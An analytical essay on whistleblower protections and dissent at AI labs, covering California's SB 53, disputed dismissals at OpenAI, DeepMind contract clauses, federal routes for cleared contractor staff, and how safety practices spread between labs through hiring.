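Most safety problems need a quick internal answer more than a lawsuit. SB 53 requires large developers to let eligible safety staff report serious dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must give anyone who files a report monthly updates on the investigation and on what it has done in response. Officers and directors who are not accused of wrongdoing must see the reports at least once a quarter. Illinois will require the same from January 2027.

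The monthly update is probably the most useful part for safety culture, because an employee who hears nothing may assume that nobody read her report. The summary for directors is quarterly, so a lab could discover a fault, debate it and release the model before the board next saw any reports.

Labs must tell eligible employees about their rights, but they do not have to publish their internal reporting rules. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Job applicants and outsiders can learn from published rules who receives a report and whether a company promises not to retaliate, but not whether managers keep that promise.

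### Dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but managers can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who has recently complained.

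SB 53 was already in force, but it probably would not have helped her, because harm to children from a consumer product doesn't normally count as a catastrophic risk. She would have needed to show that OpenAI was breaking some other law.

A larger dispute began in the autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two days earlier, in late September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised, among other things, to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, which Koch (2026) wrote with Amber Scorah and the former DeepMind scientist Alex Turner, gives both sides' statements but strongly favours the researchers.

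OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They replied that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders more than their jobs required. Korbak had been a contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Wang said an IT error had given her access to an executive's email, which she opened by accident and reported within minutes. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

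OpenAI has not published evidence for its accusation, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A lab needs to control confidential information, especially after the security failures of 2026. But if Balesni's account is accurate, OpenAI punished the kind of contact with evaluators that it had just promised to support. Other safety staff may now ask for written permission before answering an evaluator's questions, which would slow investigations even if OpenAI dismisses no one else.

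The case also exposes a gap in SB 53. All three worked on safety, so they may well have been eligible for its protection, but its list of recipients does not include independent evaluators, journalists or other labs. The law protects an employee for telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but not for giving the same facts to the evaluator investigating it, unless the evaluator is a federal authority. Adding approved evaluators to the list would fix this without giving staff a general right to leak.

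### Contract clauses at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind employees in London have contracts that forbid them to criticise Google, even after they leave. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report of November 2026, which was based on one such contract and interviews with two current employees who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. The dispute over these clauses grew after Sofia Liguori, who had resigned over Google's military contracts, spoke to the BBC.

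Google says it does not enforce the ban against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires. Staff also want it to remove the wording from existing contracts. Their request seems reasonable, because a company that does not intend to use a clause loses little by deleting it, and future managers could break an informal assurance.

Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It found that sweeping non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know this. SB 53 deals with this problem better than the federal bill because it bans companies from making such agreements with eligible staff, while the federal bill would mainly help someone who had already spoken up.

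Neither would give much protection to a researcher in London. British law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety through the proper channels, and it overrides contract terms that forbid such reports. But whistleblower law generally does not cover opinions about policy, so a former employee who tells a newspaper that Google should not work with the military depends much more on the wording of her contract.

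### How often people use these protections

No lab or regulator appears to have published figures on how many AI employees have reported dangers through these channels, or what happened to them afterwards. California's attorney general must begin publishing anonymous, aggregated information about reports from eligible staff on 1 January 2027. The state exempts the reports themselves from its public records law. New York and Illinois will publish yearly summaries of safety incidents, but their AI laws do not require figures on employee reports.

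The first California figures will be hard to interpret. If the attorney general receives only four reports in a year, labs might be fixing problems internally, few people might qualify, or staff might be afraid to come forward. Knowing how many reports employees made inside each company and how many led to a change would help, but SB 53 does not require labs to publish either number.

An AI whistleblower law that covers only safety staff could exclude other employees because of their job titles, before anyone considers whether the danger they reported was real. A similar problem arose under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protected employees of public companies who reported fraud. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries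 in 2010.

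## What changes for dissent when the work is classified?

The AI laws in California and Illinois leave reports about classified work to federal channels. One federal law covers far more lab employees than California's SB 53 does, but employees can use it only within the secrecy rules they accepted with their clearances.

### What a cleared employee accepts

An engineer signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement with the US government, before she sees anything classified. She promises not to give classified information to anyone not authorized to receive it. The promise lasts for life, even if she leaves the lab. If she breaks it, she can lose her clearance and any money she earned from the disclosure, and she may face prosecution. The form also states that it does not override her rights to report wrongdoing to Congress or to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct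 inside a government agency.

Work involving intelligence sources and methods usually requires a second agreement that adds review before publication. The engineer must submit anything she writes that might draw on the protected material, including fiction, and the agency has up to 30 working days to respond. Courts enforce these agreements strictly. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, even though the government did not claim that it contained secrets.

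An engineer who resigned over an intelligence programme could still publish her reasons, but only those that reviewers approved, and perhaps weeks after the public had lost interest.

### How secrecy divides a lab

A person with a security clearance may see only the information at that level that their task requires. Under section 3341 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, access requires both eligibility and this "need to know".

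Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees, 60 of them cleared, and eight of those work on a model at one military command. The lab's safety team has 20 people, two of whom hold clearances for a different project. The eight employees on the military project know what officers ask the model and where it fails, while the safety team knows why each safeguard exists and which failures to expect. Even the two cleared safety researchers can't ask those eight what they have seen unless an official agrees that they need to know.

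The safety team can still send warnings and test questions to the engineers at the command, who can run the tests there. Getting the results back is harder, because a list of the questions a military model answers wrongly may itself be classified.

### The lawful routes for contractor staff

The law that protects a lab employee depends on which part of the government her work is for. For most Pentagon work, it is section 4701 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. Its wording was unchanged in a copy of the U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* section dated 11 November 2026. It protects any employee of a contractor or subcontractor who reports gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a violation of law connected with a contract. It also protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", even if no one has broken the law.

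An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide, and can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the agency refuses or has issued no order after 210 days, she can sue and ask for a jury. If she agrees to the longest extension of the investigation, the wait grows to about 390 days. No employment contract can waive these rights.

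The protection does not extend to intelligence work. An engineer who learns of a problem while doing work for the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, must rely on section 3234 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*. It covers much the same wrongdoing but protects reports to fewer recipients, and it leaves enforcement to the president instead of giving her a right to sue.

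Some people may be protected by neither law. Section 4701 excludes every part of the intelligence community, but section 3234 covers contractors only if they work for one of six named agencies or for another body the president has designated as mainly an intelligence agency. An engineer working for an army intelligence unit might therefore be unprotected if the president had not designated that unit.

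Both laws also lift the ban on retaliation when a government official gives a lab a binding order to punish an employee and has the authority to do so. The ban still applies if the official only asks.

President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), after Congress had failed to extend whistleblower protections to intelligence staff. It bans retaliation and lets employees who have exhausted their agency's own process request a review by three inspectors general. The inspector general of the intelligence community decides whether to convene this panel, which can only make recommendations. The directive creates no right enforceable in court, and it does not authorise giving secrets to the press (Aftergood, *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, 2012). In 2018 Congress passed provisions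 to close gaps in the protection of contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019).

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors report an "urgent concern" to Congress, such as a serious abuse in an intelligence activity. Differences of opinion about public policy do not count. The complaint goes first to an inspector general. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still contact the intelligence committees directly, but must first get instructions on how to do so securely.

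| Route | Lab staff it covers | Who can receive the report | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4701 | Those on Pentagon contracts, outside intelligence work | Members of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Pentagon contract officials, law enforcement, courts, and company staff responsible for dealing with misconduct | Does not say how to report classified facts |
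| Section 3234 | Those working for the main intelligence agencies | Supervisors, agency heads, the director of national intelligence, inspectors general and the intelligence committees | No right to sue |
| Directive 19 | Those serving in intelligence agencies or cleared for secrets, though it does not mention contractors | Supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general and the director of national intelligence | Reviewers can only recommend |
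| 1998 act | Intelligence contractors with an urgent concern | The intelligence committees, through an inspector general | Excludes policy disagreements |

### What happens to complaints

The best recent figures come from the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026). Between October 2025 and March 2026, the office opened 318 complaints, received seven submissions as urgent concerns and completed 11 investigations, substantiating the allegations in two. The investigations ranged from contract fraud to retaliation, so two in 11 doesn't measure how often whistleblowers succeed. Some of the other nine complaints may also have been wrong.

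The office also admitted that it has trouble getting evidence. It has a legal right to direct access to records, but no technical access to most of those outside the director's office. It often has to ask for evidence from people who are close to the subject of an investigation, or even led by that subject, which it said creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction".

A complaint can take months to reach Congress. One about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, was filed in May 2025. It alleged that officials had restricted an intelligence report for political purposes and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime, according to a letter from the complainant's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the inspector general at the time thought the allegation against Gabbard did not appear credible. Congressional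 leaders received the complaint on 2 February 2026. Three weeks later, the complainant still had no instructions on how to contact the committees securely, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Gabbard's office denied holding the complaint up (Klepper, 2026).

The law entitled the complainant to those instructions even if the complaint had no merit, and the person responsible for providing them was the subject of the complaint. A bill described in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would instead require inspectors general to provide them within seven days. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in August.

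Whistleblowers may also doubt that inspectors general are independent. President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). Lawmakers from both parties warned that the administration's changes would discourage whistleblowing (Newhouse, 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*). Delay is a problem at other agencies too. In September 2026, GAO urged the Department of Homeland Security to resolve retaliation complaints on time (*Whistleblower Protection*).

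### Losing a clearance

The government can end a cleared employee's work by withdrawing her clearance, without asking her company to dismiss her. Courts seldom examine such decisions because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The navy refused him a clearance because of past criminal convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board reviewing his dismissal could check whether the navy had followed its procedures but not whether he deserved a clearance. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that executive officials are better placed to predict who might reveal secrets, but added that Congress could authorise such a review.

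Lower courts have applied *Egan* to employees who allege discrimination or retaliation. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), an employee alleged that he lost his clearance because of his race, national origin and protected speech. The court held that it could not review those claims, according to Tully Legal's *Court Denies Judicial Review in Security Clearance Revocation Discrimination Case*. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* describes a similar outcome for a former employee who accused a contractor of retaliation. A company might therefore defeat a lawsuit under section 4701 by arguing that it dismissed the engineer only because she no longer had a clearance.

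Congress banned retaliatory security clearance decisions in 2014 and later extended the ban to contractors, but it kept these cases out of court. Under section 3341, the employee appeals within the agency and then to the director of national intelligence. The agency wins if it shows it would probably have made the same decision anyway, and reviewers must give "the utmost deference" to its view of the security threat. The employee cannot appeal a suspension of up to a year while the agency investigates. An employee who wins can receive at most $300,000 in compensatory damages.

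Contractor employees normally challenge the loss of a clearance through the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, according to DCSA's *Appeal an Investigation Decision*. But if the company dismisses them first, they lose their sponsor, and the case may stall before anyone decides it, a law firm warns in Mondaq's *Can You Appeal a Revoked Security Clearance After a Job Loss*.

Gilchrist (2017) argues that *Egan* leaves intelligence whistleblowers "completely without recourse" and that judges are competent to decide retaliation claims. "Completely" is too strong, because whistleblowers can appeal inside government, but the wider argument is persuasive. A judge can see that officials suspended an engineer two days after she complained and gave no other reason, without having to predict whether she will leak secrets. Such claims are harder to decide when officials do have another reason and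 it rests on intelligence they cannot safely show her.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after giving unwelcome advice in secret, through the proper channels. In October 1949 the committee of scientists he chaired, which advised the Atomic Energy Commission, recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

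The commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance in December 1953. Its charges included his earlier ties to communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard the case the following spring. The FBI had been listening to his conversations with his lawyers. His lead lawyer had to leave the room during classified testimony because he had no clearance. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one, on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

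The majority of the Atomic Energy Commission said J. Robert Oppenheimer had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb, and denied him clearance because of his associations and "defects" of character. It had some grounds, because he admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But officials already knew about most of his past when they cleared him in 1947. He gave his advice on the hydrogen bomb, which made him enemies, after that.

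In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance because the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules. The case is still worrying for cleared employees because it shows how easily officials could find a reason to revoke a clearance in an old file. Employees with debts, foreign relatives or an omission on a form may hesitate to annoy the people who can reopen their files.

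### The case for secrecy

Military secrets about AI are often worth keeping. If a model mistakes tanks for lorries under a certain kind of netting, publishing the fault would show an enemy how to hide tanks. A report on the model's mistakes could also reveal which places the military watches and how it gets its information.

Cleared engineers can also see things that nobody else with safety training can. Anthropic could not read the military's prompts to Claude, whereas OpenAI planned to involve cleared staff in its deployment. An engineer on site can tell an officer that an answer from the model is a guess, and the officer may listen because the engineer is helping with the mission. If the engineer resigns in protest, the replacement may know less about how the model fails.

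Official channels sometimes work. After receiving information through its hotline, the Intelligence Community Inspector General inspected the office that keeps the intelligence director's operations running in an emergency. It made nine recommendations, and managers had acted on several before the president's State of the Union address on 24 February 2026. The problems concerned readiness and working conditions, which managers had good reason to fix. They may be slower to accept a complaint about a use of AI that they chose.

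### A filter removed from a classified model

Suppose a lab runs a model for a military command, and one filter stops it from identifying a person as a target when the evidence is weak. Officials ask the lab to remove the filter, as Google's reported contract would allow, and the lab agrees. A cleared engineer looks at the last 1,000 requests before the change. The filter blocked 30 of them, and analysts later found that ten of the 30 involved the wrong person. At 300 requests a day, the model could now be suggesting about three wrong people every day:

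300 × 10 ÷ 1,000 = 3

She can raise this with a supervisor who is cleared for the programme. Section 4701 would also protect a report to a company official responsible for handling misconduct, to the Pentagon official who oversees the contract or to an inspector general, provided she uses a secure system. It covers reports to members of Congress too, but does not expressly allow her to give them classified material, so she would be wise to ask the inspector general how to arrange a secure meeting.

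An employee with clearance may not give classified details of her work to a journalist, an independent evaluator, a union or California's attorney general. She also may not share them with most of her colleagues, or even with the lab's chief executive if he is not cleared for the programme.

The removal may well be lawful, particularly if an officer still approves every strike. She would then have to argue that the removal creates a substantial and specific danger to public safety. Her figures would help, because courts applying the same phrase to federal employees consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. A general objection to AI targeting would probably fail. Danger to people abroad might not count, as under New York's law. If the user were an intelligence agency, officials might dismiss her complaint as a policy disagreement, which would not qualify as an urgent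 concern.

Even a protected report does not oblige anyone to restore the filter. The inspector general could confirm her figures, find no violation and leave the decision with the command. New rules would give her more grounds for a report. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) has a section on applying the intelligence agencies' AI policies to publicly available models in classified environments. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would require labels on AI outputs used in lethal targeting. If the bill became law, she might be able to report an intelligence agency's unlabelled list of targets as a violation.

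Her own safety team might learn very little. If the lab's uncleared staff maintain the filter, they may know that someone switched it off, but not what happened next. She could ask officials to approve an unclassified summary, saying for example that the model misidentifies people more often when it has only one source. She could also formally challenge the classification of her figures, since government rules forbid classifying information to hide violations of law or administrative error. If both requests failed, the lab could ask the Pentagon to admit one of the lab's safety researchers to the programme. That researcher could check her figures and argue for a fix, but would have to do so without telling the other 19 members of the team why it was needed.

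## Do people who change employers carry safety practices with them?

A cleared engineer who leaves a lab must keep her classified work secret for life, but she can take most of her other experience to her next employer. Economists have good evidence that technical knowledge moves this way, but there is much less evidence about safety practices. Nobody seems to have measured how safety practices move between AI labs. It is also hard to tell whether staff moves spread a practice, because the labs were reading each other's policies, answering the same governments and working with the same outside evaluators during the same period.

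### Evidence from patents

A patent names its inventors and its owner, so researchers studying learning by hiring can see when an engineer has changed firms. A patent also cites earlier patents, which gives a record of whose ideas the engineer built on, though only a rough one because patent examiners add many of the citations.

*Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) examines citations to important semiconductor patents. It finds that knowledge stayed local only in certain regions, notably Silicon Valley, where engineers often moved between nearby firms.

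*Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) followed 28 engineers who had patented for American semiconductor firms and later for firms in Korea or Taiwan. After moving, the engineers made 572 citations to earlier patents. The study compared each cited patent with an uncited one of the same technical class and similar date. The cited patents belonged to the engineer's old employer significantly more often. They also came more often from the region the engineer had left, but that difference was small enough to be chance.

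The engineers who returned to Korea often had authority as well as knowledge. In 1989, 14 of the 36 people leading Samsung's development teams had worked overseas.

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, found that hiring an engineer from another firm was more likely to transfer knowledge when the hiring firm was less committed to its existing technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's own, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core areas. If safety practices spread in the same way, a newcomer would have the least influence in a large lab's main training team, where ways of working are most settled, and the most in a young lab or a new team.

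However, a firm that hires an expert because it is about to enter a field might have used the expert's published ideas anyway. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, partly addressed this problem by comparing how often hiring firms cited each recruit's earlier patents and similar patents by other inventors, before and after the move. The firms had cited the recruits' patents more than the similar ones even before the move, so simpler comparisons had exaggerated the effect of hiring. After Singh and Agrawal accounted for this difference, the firms' use of recruits' earlier ideas still roughly tripled, rising by about 202%.

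But almost half of the increase came from recruits building on their own earlier work. Only about a third came from inventors other than the recruits and their collaborators. Singh and Agrawal expected the recruits' share to shrink as colleagues picked up the ideas, but that share stayed fairly constant. Much of what looks like a firm learning from recruits is therefore recruits continuing their own work. A safety practice that depended on one person would probably end when that person left.

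Knowledge can also return to the employer that someone left. *Should auld acquaintance be forgot* (Corredoira and Rosenkopf, 2012) found that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired them, presumably because former colleagues kept talking. A lab that loses a safety researcher might similarly hear about better methods from her later, if both employers let her and her former colleagues discuss their work.

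### Non-compete agreements

Non-compete contracts can slow this down by stopping people who leave a company from joining its rivals for a set time. Michigan refused to enforce such contracts until 1985, when its legislature repealed the ban while reforming antitrust law. The repeal was apparently accidental, which gave researchers something close to an experiment.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used the patent histories of 98,468 inventors to compare Michigan with other states that did not enforce non-competes. In this draft of their study, they estimated that Michigan inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the other states. The effect was stronger for inventors with narrow specialisms, whose likely new employers were mostly competitors, as is true of many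 AI safety researchers.

*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) examined changes in several states' noncompete laws. Stricter enforcement encouraged firms to spend more on research, but reduced inventors' mobility and appeared to slow the spread of knowledge. The researchers reported in a summary for ProMarket that corporate patenting fell by about 14% within five years of a typical increase in enforceability.

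California has refused to enforce most non-competes since the nineteenth century, so staff at AI labs there can usually join a rival at once. In London, however, TechSpot reported that Google DeepMind staff working on projects such as Gemini often faced six-month non-competes, and that some senior researchers faced a year. Google said that it used the agreements selectively to protect sensitive work. After a year away, a safety researcher's knowledge of how to test models might be out of date, because her new employer may have replaced the models she knew how to test.

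### Heart surgeons and stock analysts

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital. Their data covered 38,577 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania. A surgeon's patients were less likely to die at a hospital where the surgeon had recently operated more often. Recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference.

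Each surgeon had the same training and dexterity at every hospital, so some of their skill probably depended on knowing a particular hospital's nurses, anaesthetists and equipment. The study is only indirect evidence about people who change employers, because the surgeons divided their time between hospitals rather than changing jobs.

Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda reported in 2008 that star stock analysts who switched firms usually performed worse for years afterwards, but those who moved with colleagues showed no significant decline.

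Some safety practices are easier than others to carry to a new employer. A researcher who knows how to test whether a model is lying can run that test almost anywhere, given the model and a computer. Getting a launch delayed because of the result is harder, because she needs colleagues who will give her the model early enough and an executive who will accept the delay. Her former colleagues may have spent years arguing for those arrangements, perhaps before she joined.

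People who change employers are therefore likely to bring technical safety methods with them about as readily as other engineering knowledge. Practices that can stop a launch will probably transfer mainly when people move as a group or are hired to lead.

### Anthropic's founders

Safety practices should have transferred most easily to Anthropic. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded the company in 2021 with a group of former OpenAI colleagues. They moved together, ran the new company and did not have to overcome established habits there.

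Anthropic's founders clearly brought technical knowledge with them from OpenAI. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had contributed to a 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences, and Anthropic soon applied the method to its own language models. But the paper was public and several DeepMind researchers had co-written it, so a lab could have learned the method without hiring anyone who worked on it.

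The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic probably took some caution with them too. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model because it feared misuse, and then released it in stages. Amodei and Jack Clark, who both later co-founded Anthropic, were senior staff at OpenAI at the time. Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back until the following March, saying that it did not want to speed up a race between labs. The two decisions are similar, and some of the same people were involved in both. Anthropic was also a small company and may have had practical reasons to wait.

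Amodei has said that arguing with someone else's vision for a company is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. On that account, Anthropic's founders took with them ideas they had been unable to put into practice at OpenAI, rather than copying how it worked. Patent studies would not distinguish this from learning by hiring.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Its founders cannot have brought this policy from OpenAI, because OpenAI did not have one.

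Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models and is now called METR, with originating the approach. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, and Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation, had both worked at OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff therefore influenced the policy from both inside and outside Anthropic. A study that tracked only moves between labs would miss the outside influence.

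### How safety frameworks spread

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both use the same basic method as Anthropic's policy, in which the lab names dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them, tests its models during development and adds safeguards when a model reaches a threshold.

The first versions all timed their tests by "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase, OpenAI after every doubling and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. A 16-fold increase would therefore require about four rounds of testing under OpenAI's rule, two under Anthropic's and one under Google DeepMind's.

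The common unit and different numbers suggest that staff read a rival's policy and adapted it, which would not have required hiring anyone from that rival. Aleksander Madry, who led the team responsible for OpenAI's framework, was a professor from MIT.

Governments were also asking for such documents. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies and suggested what these should cover, including how they would manage risk as models grew more capable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs (xAI's was a draft) in the first half of February 2025. The deadline explains this timing much better than the arrival of staff from other labs does.

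| Company | First framework | Relevant moves between labs | Other likely influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Founders came from OpenAI | ARC Evals' proposal |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | No prominent hire from Anthropic | Anthropic's policy, the British government's request and outside evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | No prominent hire from Anthropic or OpenAI | Its rivals' frameworks and the Seoul summit |
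| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI | February 2025 | None that would explain the shared date | The Paris deadline |

Safety practices can also spread between labs through outside evaluators. ARC Evals tested early models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023, and Britain's state AI institute later tested models from several labs. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, so staff at each company could learn how the other worked without changing jobs.

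A safety framework matters only if the lab acts on it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. No known hire explains these decisions, which probably came close together because the two companies' models had reached similar abilities.

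People who wrote a policy may later change it. Anthropic's founders were still running the company in February 2026, when it replaced its firm promise to pause with a weaker, conditional one. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, so having one is very weak evidence of a lab's norms. Evidence that people carry practices between employers now has to come from practices that the law does not require and no lab has published.

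### Safety leaders who changed labs

Several people who led safety work have changed employers since 2024. Jan Leike, who had been in charge of OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, left in 2024 and joined Anthropic later the same month. He said his new team would work on much the same problems, including how to automate safety research. He took his research programme with him, but he could not take OpenAI's promise to give that research a fifth of the computing power the company had secured when it made the promise.

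John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. He left about six months later for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up. Even a senior researcher would struggle to establish a lasting safety practice in that time.

In January 2026, Andrea Vallone joined Anthropic from OpenAI, where she had led work on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress. The next month, Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. He took over a preparedness framework that was already more than two years old. If he brought any practices from Anthropic, they would show up in how OpenAI used that framework, for example by testing earlier or holding more launches until results were in. OpenAI has not published the records that would show such a change.

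Max Schwarzer's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 is less informative because his job was mainly to improve models rather than to decide whether they were safe to release.

### Where researchers are going

Anthropic has gained the most from recent moves between AI labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from Zeki Data, a British data company, on the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months. Of these, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind hired about two people for each one it lost in the third quarter of 2026, down from 12 in the spring of 2023. In 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one it lost, and Anthropic hired 22.

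Zeki tracked 20,900 people at ten companies through public information, so it may have missed some staff. It sells this kind of data and gained publicity by giving its analysis exclusively to Fortune. The numbers may still be right, but outsiders cannot easily check them.

Earlier figures show a similar pattern. SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) stated that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. SignalFire is a venture capital firm that uses its talent data to promote itself. It acknowledged that some of the imbalance was to be expected because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind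 had a larger, longer-serving staff.

A ratio of how many people move each way between two labs can be lopsided just because one lab is larger. If one lab has 2,000 engineers and another has 500, and 2% of each group join the other lab, 40 people will go one way and ten the other, a ratio of four to one, even though engineers at both labs were equally likely to switch.

None of these figures separates safety staff from everyone else. Zeki also excludes managers and executives, who have the most power to introduce a practice. Its count would therefore leave out people like Jeff Dean, whom Turner had thought Google could not risk losing over the Pentagon deal. Dean left in August 2026 to found a start-up with three colleagues.

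Anthropic's fast growth makes it harder to tell which way practices are moving. Its research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year since 2022, according to Nolan. At that rate, even if everyone from two years earlier had stayed, they would make up only 16% of the staff. Newcomers from OpenAI and DeepMind might adopt Anthropic's habits, but there are enough of them to change those habits too. Many may also have chosen Anthropic because they already agreed with it, as Schneider's theory predicts.

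Hiring may become a more important way for safety knowledge to spread between labs as they publish less. In 2025, DeepMind introduced a stricter review of research papers, with a six-month delay for some work on generative AI. The Financial Times reported that this made it harder to publish studies exposing weaknesses in DeepMind's products. A rival's safety team that would once have read about such a weakness may now have to hire someone who knows about it.

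### From government to the labs

Labs have been recruiting from intelligence and law enforcement agencies mainly to protect their secrets. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs watching its own employees. It also has a national security advisory council, whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA.

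Protecting a model from theft can be a safety measure, since a thief could remove its safeguards. But people trained in counterintelligence learn to limit who knows about a weakness, while accident prevention usually depends on telling everyone who might repeat the mistake. Accident investigators also need employees to volunteer what they did wrong, and employees may be less willing to do so if they think those investigators work with the people checking who had access to a leaked document.

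One person can be responsible for both kinds of work. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. The public does not know whether he has ever argued for delaying a model because of how it behaved.

OpenAI's most prominent recent hire from government has a different purpose. On 2 November 2026, it announced that Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the army, would become senior counsellor for national security modernisation. He had left the Pentagon two months earlier after reported clashes with Hegseth over promotions and the scale of modernisation. *OpenAI's hire of former Pentagon official Dan Driscoll is part of 'trend'* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who thinks OpenAI wants to strengthen its relationship and business with government. In the army,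 Driscoll had promoted cheap drones and commercial software and cut rules for contractors. OpenAI says he will work on the responsible use of AI, but he has mostly worked on getting technology adopted faster.

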